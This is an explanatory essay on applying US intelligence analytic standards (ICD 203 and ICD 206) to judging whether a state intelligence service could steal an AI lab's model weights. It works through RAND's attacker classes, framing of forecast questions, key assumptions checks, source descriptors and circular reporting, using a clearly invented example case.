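# Using US intelligence analytic standards to assess who could attack an AI lab

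## What the intelligence standards require and why they were written

An AI lab that has trained a leading model must decide how much to spend on protecting it, and a government may have to decide whether to help. Both decisions depend on what attackers can do and what they are likely to try, but attackers hide most of the evidence. Intelligence services keep their targets secret, careful intruders leave few traces, and a company that has had something stolen may not disclose the theft or even discover it. Someone still has to write an assessment from this incomplete evidence, and someone else has to act on it.

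US intelligence agencies have long had to judge opponents they can only partly see, and they do so under common written rules. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203, "Analytic Standards" (ICD 203), which applies to the US intelligence community, the government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence under the coordination of the Director of National Intelligence. It requires analysts to describe their sources, say how likely an event is and how solid the grounds for that judgment are, identify their assumptions, and consider explanations other than their own. Although the rules were not written with AI labs in mind, someone reading a threat assessment at a lab is in much the same position as someone reading an intelligence estimate. Both have to weigh a conclusion without seeing most of what it is based on.

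In a hypothetical case, a large state's intelligence service may want an AI lab's flagship model, and the lab's board wants to know the chance that the service will copy the model's weights within the next twelve months.

### What an attacker could take, and who might try

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that a thief can immediately use the model, or train it further for new purposes, without paying for the research that produced it. The weights may also reveal some of the techniques behind the model.

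Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up much of the original's ability without anyone copying its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models, because a smaller model that imitates a larger one is cheaper and faster to run. An outsider can do it with little more than access to the model's public service and many queries. Isolating the servers that hold the weights does not prevent this, and an intruder inside the network could still steal the weights even if the lab limited queries. The claim "they stole our model" is therefore too vague to assess. If a foreign company releases a model that behaves suspiciously like the lab's, the cause might be stolen weights, distillation, leaked know-how or independent work, and each calls for a different response.

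RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights divided attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by the attacker's operational capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes. Each class sets a rough ceiling on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Head start | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones attacking at random |
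| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
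| OC4 | 100 people with skills in hacking, human spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their few highest priorities |

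The scale classifies operations, and one state can mount operations of several classes. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they care about most and has a hundred times the budget. In the invented case, then, the board cannot yet tell from the phrase "a state intelligence service" which class of operation it faces. The service might treat the lab as one target among a hundred, or as one of the very few that justify a thousand people and years of work.

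The burden of defence also rises with the class of attacker. RAND pairs each class with a security level meant to stop it. For algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how behind a model), Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the two lowest levels amount to good ordinary practice and put little burden on daily work. At the two highest, a lab would need isolated facilities shielded against stray signals, staff vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel, and might need government help to do all this. They expect security to conflict less with productivity for weights, which a lab can keep in one place. Even so, overestimating the attacker by one class could lead a lab to reorganise itself unnecessarily, while underestimating it by one class could leave the lab without a real defence.

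RAND defines its classes by capacity alone. They do not give the probability that a particular service will target this lab, or that it will succeed. For that, the board depends on someone's judgment from incomplete evidence, and the intelligence standards govern that kind of judgment.

### From the Iraq estimate to ICD 203

In October 2002 the US intelligence community judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, its most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A US-led coalition invaded in March 2003, and the search that followed found no stockpiles.

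Among its many faults, the Iraq estimate attached levels of confidence to its judgments without explaining what the levels meant, and this fault bears directly on the later rules. The habit was a general one, according to a National Intelligence University paper that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released under freedom of information law (ODNI 2024). In the early 2000s, analysts stated confidence more and more often, with no clear definition or criteria. A policymaker who read "high confidence" had no way to know whether it reflected several independent sources, one trusted source or a belief that the analysts had held for years. Clear definitions would not have made the Iraq estimate correct, but they would have given its readers an obvious thing to ask about.

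The university's authors name the estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the two events that moved Congress to legislate. The result was the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. One of its sections, now in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, obliges the Director of National Intelligence to put a person or office in charge of the quality of finished analysis. Whoever holds the job may oversee analysis in general but may take no direct part in producing any particular piece of it. The job includes regular, detailed reviews, and the section lists what reviewers should check:

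- whether the analysts drew on all available sources;
- whether they described the quality and reliability of those sources;
- whether they properly expressed their uncertainty or confidence;
- whether they kept the underlying intelligence apart from their own assumptions and judgments;
- whether they included alternative analyses where appropriate.

A companion section gave analysts in the Director's own office somebody to approach about bias or political pressure.

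Written standards existed before the law. George H. W. Bush issued some in 1976, when he was head of the CIA, and they later served as a foundation for ICD 203, according to CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), a report on a conference that ODNI sponsored. But the government did not set up a programme to rate analysis against such standards until 2006. Judging by the Iraq estimate, written standards have little effect when nobody checks whether analysis meets them.

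ICD 203 dates from 21 June 2007, under Director Mike McConnell. *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the directive's instruction that analysts must not distort an assessment to support "a particular policy, political viewpoint, or audience". The first version also required analysts to give a level of confidence and explain its basis, but it did not define the levels, and agencies continued to use different criteria.

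Director James Clapper signed a rewritten version on 2 January 2015, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is still the core of the current text. Analysts must now take their probability words from a fixed table and state confidence levels and likelihoods in separate sentences. The rewrite also includes a standard on charts and other visual material, which CENTRA Technology traces to 2014 and to President Obama's habit of taking his intelligence briefings on an iPad.

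The directive has since had two technical amendments, and anyone quoting it should check which version they have, because the unamended text still circulates. One amendment changed who serves as ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias, politicisation or lapses from the standards. In the version ODNI first issued in 2015, the head of its analytic standards group did this job alongside other duties. The ombuds is now a senior executive who holds no other post in the office. The published copy of this amendment is dated 21 January 2022, which must be a mistake, because it cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022. The other amendment makes agency heads responsible for making sure their analysts are trained on the standards every year. It carries out a law of December 2022 and probably dates from June 2023, when the Director last approved the standards.

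Congress changed the law on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Code now requires the yearly training to be a separate course and to cover how to report bias or politicisation. Congress also ended its annual briefing on the reviews of finished analysis, but it now gets more detail on complaints, through a yearly report that must list every intelligence product reported to the ombuds. The training law expires in December 2027, while the training clause in the directive has no end date.

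No newer version of ICD 203 appears to have been published by December 2026. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive, under a notice that intelligence policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". In July, an independent list, FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no version later than the 2015 text. The review could still change the standards, but nothing public indicates how.

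### The five standards and the nine tradecraft standards

ICD 203 sets out five analytic standards, the fifth of which contains nine more. The first four are short and easy to apply to the invented case.

Analysis must be objective. Analysts must be aware of their own assumptions, consider contrary information and abandon an earlier judgment when new developments require it. If last year's assessment concluded that no state was interested in the lab, this year's author may not repeat that conclusion without re-examining it.

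The standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, so analysts must not shape a judgment to suit an audience or a preferred policy. In a company, the pressure to do so would more often come from a budget or a product launch.

An assessment must be timely, meaning that it reaches its readers while they can still act on it. Even a good assessment fails this standard if it arrives after the board has set the security budget.

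The analysis must also draw on all available sources of intelligence. Analysts have to identify important gaps and work with those who collect information to fill them. For the lab, this might mean asking the security team to start keeping a new record.

The fifth standard requires analysts to apply the nine tradecraft standards, where "tradecraft" means the working methods of intelligence analysis. They appear here in plain language, in the directive's order.

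| No. | What the analyst must do | The task it governs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe how good and how credible the sources, data and methods are | Describing the evidence, with source descriptions under a companion directive, ICD 206 |
| 2 | State and explain the uncertainty in each major judgment | Expressing likelihood and confidence |
| 3 | Keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgments | Writing down assumptions, and what follows if they are wrong |
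| 4 | Identify and assess plausible alternatives | Testing rival explanations and imagining other outcomes |
| 5 | Address what the reader needs to know and what the findings imply | Framing the question around a decision |
| 6 | Put a clear main message first and support it with sound reasoning | Drafting the argument |
| 7 | Say whether the judgment has changed since the last assessment, and why | Updating |
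| 8 | Make the most accurate judgment possible, precisely enough to check later | Committing to an answer and scoring it |
| 9 | Use charts, maps or tables where they convey the point better than text | Presenting the results |

The first four standards come almost directly from the 2004 law, in which Congress's list for reviewers names sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives, in that order. The conference report from CENTRA Technology, which predates the addition of the standard on visual material, likewise traces four standards to the law and four to other origins. This history helps explain why four of the nine standards deal with ways an analyst can mislead a reader about how much anyone really knows, which is what went wrong with "high confidence" in 2002.

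Standard 8, which is easy to overlook, guards against excessive caution. An author who worries only about overclaiming will be tempted to write that a state service "could" obtain the weights and that the lab "cannot rule out" an attempt. Both statements are true of nearly any lab and any capable state, so they are useless to a board. Under ODNI's text, analysts should not avoid a difficult judgment to lower the risk of being wrong. They should address the likelihood, timing and nature of the outcome, so that somebody can later check whether they were right. "The service will probably not copy the weights of the flagship model within twelve months" meets the standard because it is specific enough that it could turn out to be badly wrong.

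For the most part, the directive sets out qualities that finished analysis should have and leaves the choice of method to the analyst. The keynote speaker at the 2020 conference called it an ethical document for this reason. Standard 4, for example, calls for a systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses but prescribes no procedure. A hurried reviewer could pass an analyst who spent a week testing four explanations against every piece of evidence, as well as one who added a paragraph headed "Alternatives" on the last afternoon. According to CENTRA Technology, people inside the intelligence community worried that on-and-off emphasis on the standards had turned them into a box-checking exercise, and that rules meant to improve analysis might get in the way of critical thinking. The conference report gives no measurements on either point, so these remain the impressions of experienced people.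 They are a reason to treat the nine standards as goals that the analyst still needs methods to meet.

The directive also has analysts apply the standards in a way that suits each product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, and it allows agencies to add standards of their own. A two-paragraph warning about a suspicious login, for example, does not need to be as elaborate as a yearly threat assessment.

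### Whom the directive binds

ICD 203 applies to the US intelligence community as defined by the National Security Act of 1947, and to any other part of government added by the President, or jointly by the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned. It does not cover purely law enforcement information. If police were investigating a lab employee for copying files, their case file would not have to meet the standards, but any intelligence in it, and any analysis of that intelligence, would.

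Even agencies covered by the standards have not always put them into practice. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023), the US Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that during the COVID-19 pandemic new analysts at three military intelligence centres and at US Cyber Command went without training on the tradecraft standards. Cyber Command also had no internal programme at the time for reviewing its analysis, though it planned to bring one back. Cyber Command runs US military operations in cyberspace, so a lab might expect its analysts to be among those who know most about state hackers. Readers can tell from a government label which rules applied to a threat assessment, but they have to check the text to see whether it met them.

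AI labs, think tanks and security companies don't have to follow ICD 203. A lab reporting on hackers who misuse its models, or a security company attributing a break-in to a foreign state, can choose whether to apply it. Some private intelligence teams and agencies in allied countries regularly review their past work, in some cases against ICD 203, according to CENTRA Technology. Australia's Office of National Intelligence adopted much of the American framework with adjusted wording. Britain had developed its own common standards by 2018, after an official inquiry into its intelligence on Iraq.

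A lab that adopts the directive also has to adjust it. Government analysts write for "customers of U.S. intelligence" and consider the implications for US interests; an analyst at a lab would substitute the board, the security chief or perhaps a regulator. Those changes take a few minutes, but the oversight is harder to copy. An intelligence agency has its own review programme, ODNI has another above it, and analysts can complain in confidence to an ombuds. An author at a lab may have only a manager, who may also be asking for a larger security budget.

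## Framing the question and writing down the assumptions

The board in the invented case starts by asking, "Can a state steal our model?" No later event could prove a "yes" wrong, because even if the service never tried, it might still have been able to succeed.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual for US military intelligence analysts, lists four common ways to state a question badly:

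- The question presupposes its answer. The agency's example is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" A lab's version might be "Which employee is working for the service?"
- It contains an untested assumption, as in "When the service has our weights, how soon will it use them?"
- It is too broad or ambiguous, like "How secure are we?"
- It is too narrow or misdirected, like "Will the service send our researchers phishing emails?"

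The agency's remedies include paraphrasing the question, turning it around, widening or narrowing it, and asking repeatedly why someone wants the answer. With practice this takes five to ten minutes. In the invented case, the board wants the answer because it must vote in January 2027 whether to pay for an isolated facility for the weights. It would need the facility only if the present defences are likely to fail against this service. The question is therefore whether those defences will hold for the year the budget covers.

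### Capability, intent and opportunity

The word "can" also combines three separate judgments. Capability is what the service has the people, tools and money to do. Intent is whether it wants the weights enough to commit the resources and accept the risk of going after them. Opportunity is whether the lab's defences leave a way in at the time. A theft requires all three. Evidence of capability comes from the service's past operations, evidence of intent from its government's aims and orders, and evidence of opportunity from the lab's own systems.

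Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a Cold War paper that the CIA released in 1994, distinguishes "gross" capability, which ignores any opposition, from "net" capability, which allows for it. For example, China's ability to send and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina was a gross capability, while its ability to take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces opposed it was a net one. RAND's operational capacity classes describe something close to gross capability, since they are the same whether the target is a start-up or a defence ministry. An analyst has to know the lab's defences to say what an OC4 operation could achieve against it.

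The analysts who need that knowledge often don't have it. Smith complained that intelligence agencies did not know US war plans, and that the military discouraged them from judging how American forces would fare. National estimates therefore did not cover how a Soviet invasion of western Europe would probably go, and policymakers sometimes had to work such things out themselves, "off the cuff". Similarly, an outside analyst writing for a lab may know the service well but know little about the lab's access controls, while the security team knows the controls but little about the service. Unless they work together, the board has to guess at what is missing.

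On intent, Smith gave three grounds for judging that a state will not use a capability. The action may serve none of the state's objectives (Britain could have conquered Iceland but had no reason to), its leaders may be unable to take it for political, moral or psychological reasons, or the consequences may outweigh the gain. Smith also warned that objectives change, sometimes without a change of government, and gave the example of the Yugoslav leader Tito, whom few people had thought capable of turning against Stalin. An author who writes that an intelligence service would not risk a diplomatic crisis over an AI model is relying on the third ground, and should say what evidence there is that the service's government fears such a crisis.

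Readers can easily mistake a statement about capability for a forecast. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) ran four experiments in which people saw how much a product varied and wrote sentences about it using "can" or "will". When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the extreme, which is usually improbable. But in a fifth experiment, people took "can" to imply that an outcome was probable. An analyst who writes "the service can copy the weights" to describe the worst case may therefore leave the board believing that the worst case is likely. We can't tell from sentences about batteries how badly a board would misread a threat assessment, but an author can guard against this misreading by adding one sentence with the actual forecast.

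Other mistakes are just as easy to make. "The service has made AI a priority" describes only intent, but a reader may conclude that the service also has the means. An auditor who finds an unprotected server has found an opportunity, but not evidence that anyone plans to use it. "We have seen no attempts" could mean that the service isn't interested or that the lab failed to notice them.

### Details that change the answer

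RAND (2024) asked experts to rate how feasible 38 ways of attacking model weights were for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It gave the experts written definitions so that they would all answer the same question. A reader who skips the definitions can misread the scores in several ways.

| Detail | RAND's definition | What a reader gets wrong by missing it |
|---|---|---|
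| Attacker | The actor in the class most capable of that attack | Takes an OC3 score as true of every OC3 attacker, though the class includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| Asset | The weights, with imitation of them counted as well as theft | Treats the risk of distillation through the public service as a risk that someone will copy the files |
| Defences | An average tech company with only commonly available security; if an attack is aimed at a specific defence, the company has that defence | Applies the score unchanged to a lab with much stronger or weaker protection |
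| Period | What is feasible at the time of scoring | Reads a 2024 score as a forecast for 2027, or as a chance per year |
| Success | A step that directly advances the theft | Reads a high score as a high chance of losing the weights |
| Number of attempts | A single operation | Takes a low score as reassurance, although the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises with the number of attempts |
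| Willingness | The attacker would accept the cost and risk of this method if it were needed to steal the weights | Takes a low score as proof that the attacker is unable to do it |

The definition of success probably causes the most trouble. RAND gives the example of a software flaw that lets an intruder run code on a random company device. The attack counts as a success if the device brings the intruder closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain, and as a failure if the device has no useful permissions. A high score for tricking employees out of their passwords therefore means only that one operation would probably get a step further at an average company. A board member who sees that score might conclude that the lab will probably lose its model.

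RAND's definition of willingness also combines capability with tolerance for risk, which the lab needs to assess separately. A low score for an armed break-in could mean that a state lacks the people to do it or that it would never take the risk. The scores are based on the assumption that the attacker is trying to steal weights, so they don't measure whether a given service wants this lab's model.

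These choices suit someone designing defences, who has good reason to consider the most capable attacker and block every useful step. But the board wants to know how likely the lab is to lose the weights, so the author has to make different choices.

### The lab's question

Every fact and number in the following case is invented. The author expects the service to mount OC4 operations. The lab's inventory lists four copies of the flagship model's weights, three in its own data centre and one with a cloud supplier. Forty employees can read the files. The author proposes this question:

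> If the lab keeps the defences it has on 1 January 2027, will the service obtain enough of the flagship model's weights to run it during 2027, by any method and in any number of operations?

Distillation does not count, but theft through the cloud supplier does. If the lab substantially changes its defences during the year, the forecast lapses and the author has to make a new one. Since the board is deciding whether to pay for an isolated facility, it needs a second estimate for the same period with the facility in place. The difference between the two estimates is the amount by which the facility would reduce the risk.

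The answer may be hard to mark because the lab may never learn of a theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. ODNI allows for this in ICD 203, which says that clear wording permits a check on accuracy "when all necessary information is available". The author can add a companion question: by 31 December 2028, will the lab or a government agency find evidence that the service obtained such a copy during 2027? Someone can mark this question on that date, although a "no" would not prove that the weights had stayed safe.

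Now that the question is settled, the author can rewrite three vague sentences from an earlier draft. The probabilities in the new versions are invented, like the rest of the case.

An analyst can rewrite "A state actor could compromise our model" as a forecast, such as "The service is very unlikely to obtain a usable copy of the weights by 31 December 2027 if the lab keeps its present defences." The original sentence describes a capability and leaves "compromise" undefined.

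An analyst could rewrite "The service is highly interested in our technology" as "During 2027 the service will probably try at least once to break into the systems that hold the weights, or to recruit someone who has access to them." Nobody can observe interest directly, but the lab has some chance of detecting an attempt.

The lab can make the assumption "Our defences have some gaps" testable by rewording it as "A hired test team, starting from an ordinary employee's account, will probably reach the stored weights within six weeks without setting off an alarm." It can then hire the team to find out. If the team succeeds, the opportunity exists, though the service might not find the same route.

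These three versions meet ICD 203's standards on precision and clear language, but they all still depend on assumptions that nobody at the lab has verified.

### The key assumptions check

ICD 203 defines assumptions as suppositions that an analyst uses to frame or support an argument. An analyst must state an assumption explicitly when the argument would fail without it or when it fills an important gap in the information. The analyst should also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment.

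A key assumptions check is a simple way to meet these demands. The author writes out the argument and lists everything that must be true for it to work. For each item, the author asks why it must be true and when it might not be, then removes any item that could be false without changing the conclusion. The check works best when done early and with other people, since authors rarely notice what they take for granted. An engineer who runs the storage systems, for example, may know about a backup that the threat analyst has never heard of.

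For the forecast that the service is very unlikely to get the weights, the check might produce this list:

| Linchpin assumption | If it is false | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab knows where every copy of the weights is | The service could take a poorly guarded copy and avoid the main defences | A storage search finds a matching file that is not in the inventory |
| The service will treat the lab as an ordinary target, with OC4 operations | The lab may face an OC5 operation with a hundred times the budget | Investigators find an attack tool built specifically for the lab's own software, or a government agency warns of a top-priority operation |
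| None of the forty employees with access is helping the service | Defences against outsiders may not matter | Access logs show someone reading the weights with no work reason |
| The lab would notice if the weights left its network | The absence of alarms is poor evidence, and a theft may already have happened | A test team sends out a dummy file of the same size and nobody responds |
| The cloud supplier protects its copy as well as the lab protects its own | The estimate describes the wrong set of defences | An audit finds supplier staff who can read the files without the lab's approval |
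| The service wants the weights themselves | It may settle for distillation, and the forecast is too high | Reliable reporting shows that the service has dropped plans to steal weights and is relying on distillation |

If the last assumption is false, the danger of theft is lower than the author thought. An author who lists only assumptions that would increase the danger if they were false will push the estimate upwards.

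The assumption about copies deserves special attention because a lab can easily create extra ones when it tests a model, backs it up or shares it with a partner. RAND includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 attack methods. Checking for them is fairly practical, because a leading model's weights take up terabytes and are hard to overlook in a proper search.

Suppose that the author puts the chance of theft at 10% if the inventory is complete and 40% if it is not, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is incomplete. The overall chance is then

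0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

An author who estimates the risk at 16% but reports 10%, with the assumption in a footnote, has left out more than a third of the risk. The author can honestly report 16%, or report 10% and say in the same sentence that the figure holds only if the inventory is complete, but the board must be able to tell which figure it has been given.

ICD 203 requires analysts to keep information, assumptions and judgments apart, so the author might write: "The lab's inventory lists four copies. We assume there are no others. We therefore judge that the service would have to get past the defences of either the lab's data centre or the cloud supplier." A reader who knows about a fifth copy can see which sentence is wrong and what depends on it.

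An indicator is useful only if someone is looking for it, so the lab should name a person to check each one and decide how often. For example, someone on the infrastructure team could search storage every month. The lab should test its alarms first, because if it would not notice a large file leaving its network, a year without alarms is very weak evidence that the service has not tried.

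## Describing the sources and what they cannot show

The statement "The lab's inventory lists four copies" is only as reliable as the inventory. A board that sees only this statement cannot tell whether an engineer compiled the inventory last week by searching every storage system or a manager wrote it from memory a year ago.

US intelligence agencies have a separate ODNI directive for describing sources and their limits, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Its three main tools are the source reference citation, the source descriptor and the source summary statement.

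### Citations, descriptors and summary statements

A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one whenever they name a source in the text, and whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. The note identifies who produced the source, when, and how to find it. It should point to the most original usable version, so an analyst who learns of a court filing from a newspaper should cite the filing. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how much they read.

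A source descriptor is a brief account of what makes one source more or less believable. Four of the factors on ODNI's list matter especially for an AI lab:

- Access is how the source came to know something. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, recall the informant code-named Curveball, who said he had worked as a chemical engineer for Iraq's biological weapons programme. His claims were fabrications, and they supplied significant evidence for the 2003 invasion. A source's own account of its access also needs checking.
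- Motive is what the source gains if people believe it.
- Age means the age of the information, which may be much greater than the age of the document. A report from November 2026 may describe a break-in from 2023.
- Denial and deception are an opponent's efforts to hide evidence and to plant false evidence. An intruder might leave another country's hacking tools behind, for example.

The descriptor should preferably go in the main text, where readers will see it, and otherwise in the endnote. According to Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a newer intelligence standard for citing public information requires a descriptor for every source. In a descriptor of Babel Street, a writer might mention that the company sells tools for research using public information, and so gains from interest in it, but has little reason to misquote a public standard.

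A source summary statement assesses all the sources together. It should describe their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the key judgments, where they support or contradict each other, and any specialist knowledge the analysts drew on. ICD 206 only "strongly encourages" these statements, but they become more important as the sources become more numerous and complex.

Two smaller rules about keeping records are also useful to a lab. Analysts must keep a record of any source that might disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, for at least a year. If their judgments cover a set period, they must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. In the invented case, someone will score the companion question at the end of 2028, so the lab should keep its notes at least until then.

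Under the other rule, an agency removes the sourcing information from one of these products before releasing it publicly. A lab reading the public version can't tell whether a claim rests on an intercepted message or on little evidence.

### Grading sources with a letter and a number

Armies and intelligence services have long used a shorter method, which British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War. They use a letter to grade the source's reliability, based mostly on its past record, and a number to grade how likely each piece of information is to be true. A "possibly true" report from a "usually reliable" source gets B3. They are supposed to assign the two grades independently, since a good source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

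*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested what the grades meant to the people who used them. In one task, 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course estimated the probability that an event would happen if a report with a particular grade predicted it. The table shows their average answers for each grade on its own.

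| Source reliability | Average probability | Information credibility | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | – | 6: cannot be judged | – |

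The officers' answers varied widely, although the averages look sensible. For a "fairly reliable" source, answers ranged from 40% to 80%. Samet had already excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so the most confused participants did not cause this spread. The officers largely agreed on the order of the grades, so a grade can help a reader sort reports from better to worse, but the reader can tell little from it about how far to trust any one report.

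Only ten of the 37 officers treated the two scales as independent, as the Army manual instructed. The other 27 expected a C source to come with a 3, a D source with a 4, and so on. When the officers weighed both grades together, a drop of two letters had about the same effect as a drop of one number.

Samet also describes an earlier Army field exercise in which matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%. Because so many of the ratings were the same, they did little to distinguish one report from another.

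Samet's study is old and small, and 16 of the captains had never used the scales before the course. But Irwin and Mandel make a similar criticism in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019). They argue that current evaluation methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity", and they would replace rigid all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that suit the context.

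For a lab, the letter also hides differences in a source's skills. A security company graded B may be excellent at taking malicious software apart but poor at working out which government sent it. The author would do better to describe the source in words and, if a number is needed, give one probability that the specific claim is true. Samet proposed a single number of this kind, and 21 of the 37 officers favoured replacing the two scales with one.

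### Six kinds of evidence about attacks on a lab

The invented assessment uses six kinds of source. The table gives an example descriptor for each, with all details invented.

| Source | Model descriptor |
|---|---|
| The lab's own logs | Complete records of access to the weights in the lab's data centre since March 2026. They do not cover the cloud supplier, and an intruder with administrator rights could have altered them. |
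| A court case | An indictment of a former employee of another AI company for copying files in 2024. Prosecutors have not yet had to prove it at trial. |
| A government advisory | A public warning that the service targets AI companies. The agency may hold secret evidence but has published none, and it does not mention model weights. |
| A security vendor's report | An account of a break-in at a customer's network by a company that sells protection against such break-ins. Its staff examined the intruders' tools themselves but do not explain why they blame the service. |
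| An anonymous press report | An article citing two unnamed officials. It does not make clear whether they saw the evidence themselves or why they spoke. |
| An expert who cannot give details | A former intelligence official who says that the service has stolen software from technology companies but cannot name a case. The official left government in 2022 and now advises security firms. |

The logs are the only first-hand evidence about this lab's systems. They can show an attempt but not what the service plans to do next year. A court case may contain unusually detailed evidence because prosecutors have to prove their claims, but it concerns someone whom investigators caught and prosecutors could charge. An analyst who studied only court cases would probably overestimate employees' share of thefts, because intelligence officers working from their own country are harder to catch and try.

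The evidence behind a government advisory, such as the 2026 US advisory on distillation, may be secret, so the reader has to decide how far to trust the agency. The lab can ask whether the agency will brief a cleared employee. If it won't, the author should report the warning as the agency's judgment, not as a fact.

A security vendor's report can be accurate despite the vendor's commercial motive, and its engineers may have seen things that nobody else has. But the vendor sees only its customers' networks, and it gets more attention for reporting on a dangerous foreign intelligence service than for reporting little activity. An analyst can separate what the vendor's staff observed, such as the intruders' code, from what they concluded about who was responsible, and rely more on the observations. Similarly, an official who talks to a newspaper may want to warn the public, or may want a bigger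 budget or a stricter export rule.

Experts who can't disclose what they know are the most awkward source, but a lab can't simply ignore them. RAND interviewed 32 people for its report on model weights, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six information security specialists in government. For a few of the most advanced attack methods, it had no public proof of use and accepted the word of several experts that they had been used. Requiring more than one expert offers some protection against one person's error or exaggeration. But RAND's experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what weaker attackers can do, so expert testimony is least reliable for the attackers with the least public evidence.

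An author can often learn more from such experts without asking for secrets. The author can ask whether they saw the evidence or heard about it, how long ago that was, and whether they would put a probability on the claim. The author can also ask whether they know if the lab's other expert is thinking of the same incident.

### Several reports with one origin

That last question matters because of circular reporting, in which several reports that seem separate all come from one source. Suppose the vendor publishes its account of the break-in. Two officials who have only read that account confirm it to a newspaper. An agency then issues its advisory, citing "industry and press reporting", and the vendor updates its website to say that the government has confirmed its findings. The lab's author now has three documents and a confirmation, but only the vendor's staff looked at the evidence.

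Counting the same evidence more than once can change an estimate substantially. Suppose the author starts with a 10% chance that the service was behind the break-in, or odds of 1 to 9, and that the vendor would be three times as likely to publish this report if the claim were true as if it were false. The report triples the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. If the author then treats the article and the advisory as two more independent reports of the same strength, the odds triple twice more, to 27 to 9, a 75% chance, even though the article and the advisory add no new evidence.

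People seem to easily mistake overlapping evidence for independent evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which participants using a structured technique for weighing evidence tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse. Telling people to "watch for duplication" may therefore not be enough.

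A more reliable precaution is for the author to trace each report's information back to someone who observed something, and to write down each source along the way. ICD 206's rule about citing the most original source already requires part of this work. Shared wording, shared mistakes and closely spaced dates suggest that reports have a common origin. If the trail ends at an anonymous official, the author should say so and avoid counting the report as confirmation. A later report may still add evidence if its writer checked the claim separately, such as by obtaining the malicious software and testing it.

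### A source summary statement for the invented case

The author could put the following statement near the front of the assessment. All of its facts are invented.

We drew on the lab's access logs from March to December 2026, a security vendor's report, a newspaper article, a government advisory, an indictment in another company's case and interviews with two former intelligence officials. Our judgment of the lab's defences relies mainly on the logs, which are first-hand and complete for the lab's data centre. We have no logs from the cloud supplier, which holds one of the four known copies of the weights. An engineer who runs the storage systems checked our account of the defences. Our judgment that the service will probably attempt a theft relies mainly on the vendor's report. The article and the advisory appear to repeat that report, so we count all three as one source. Both former officials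 say that the service has stolen software before, but we could not establish whether they mean the same incident. They disagree about whether it would now prefer distillation to theft. We learned from the indictment that an insider may have copied files at the other company, but it contains no evidence about this service. We could not rely on any of these sources to reveal a successful theft.

A board member can act on this. For instance, the lab might get the missing supplier logs with one request before the January vote, but no request will fill the gap described in the final sentence.

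### What silence is worth

Nobody has found any sign that the service copied the weights during 2026. How much that should reassure the board depends on how likely it is that a theft would have been detected.

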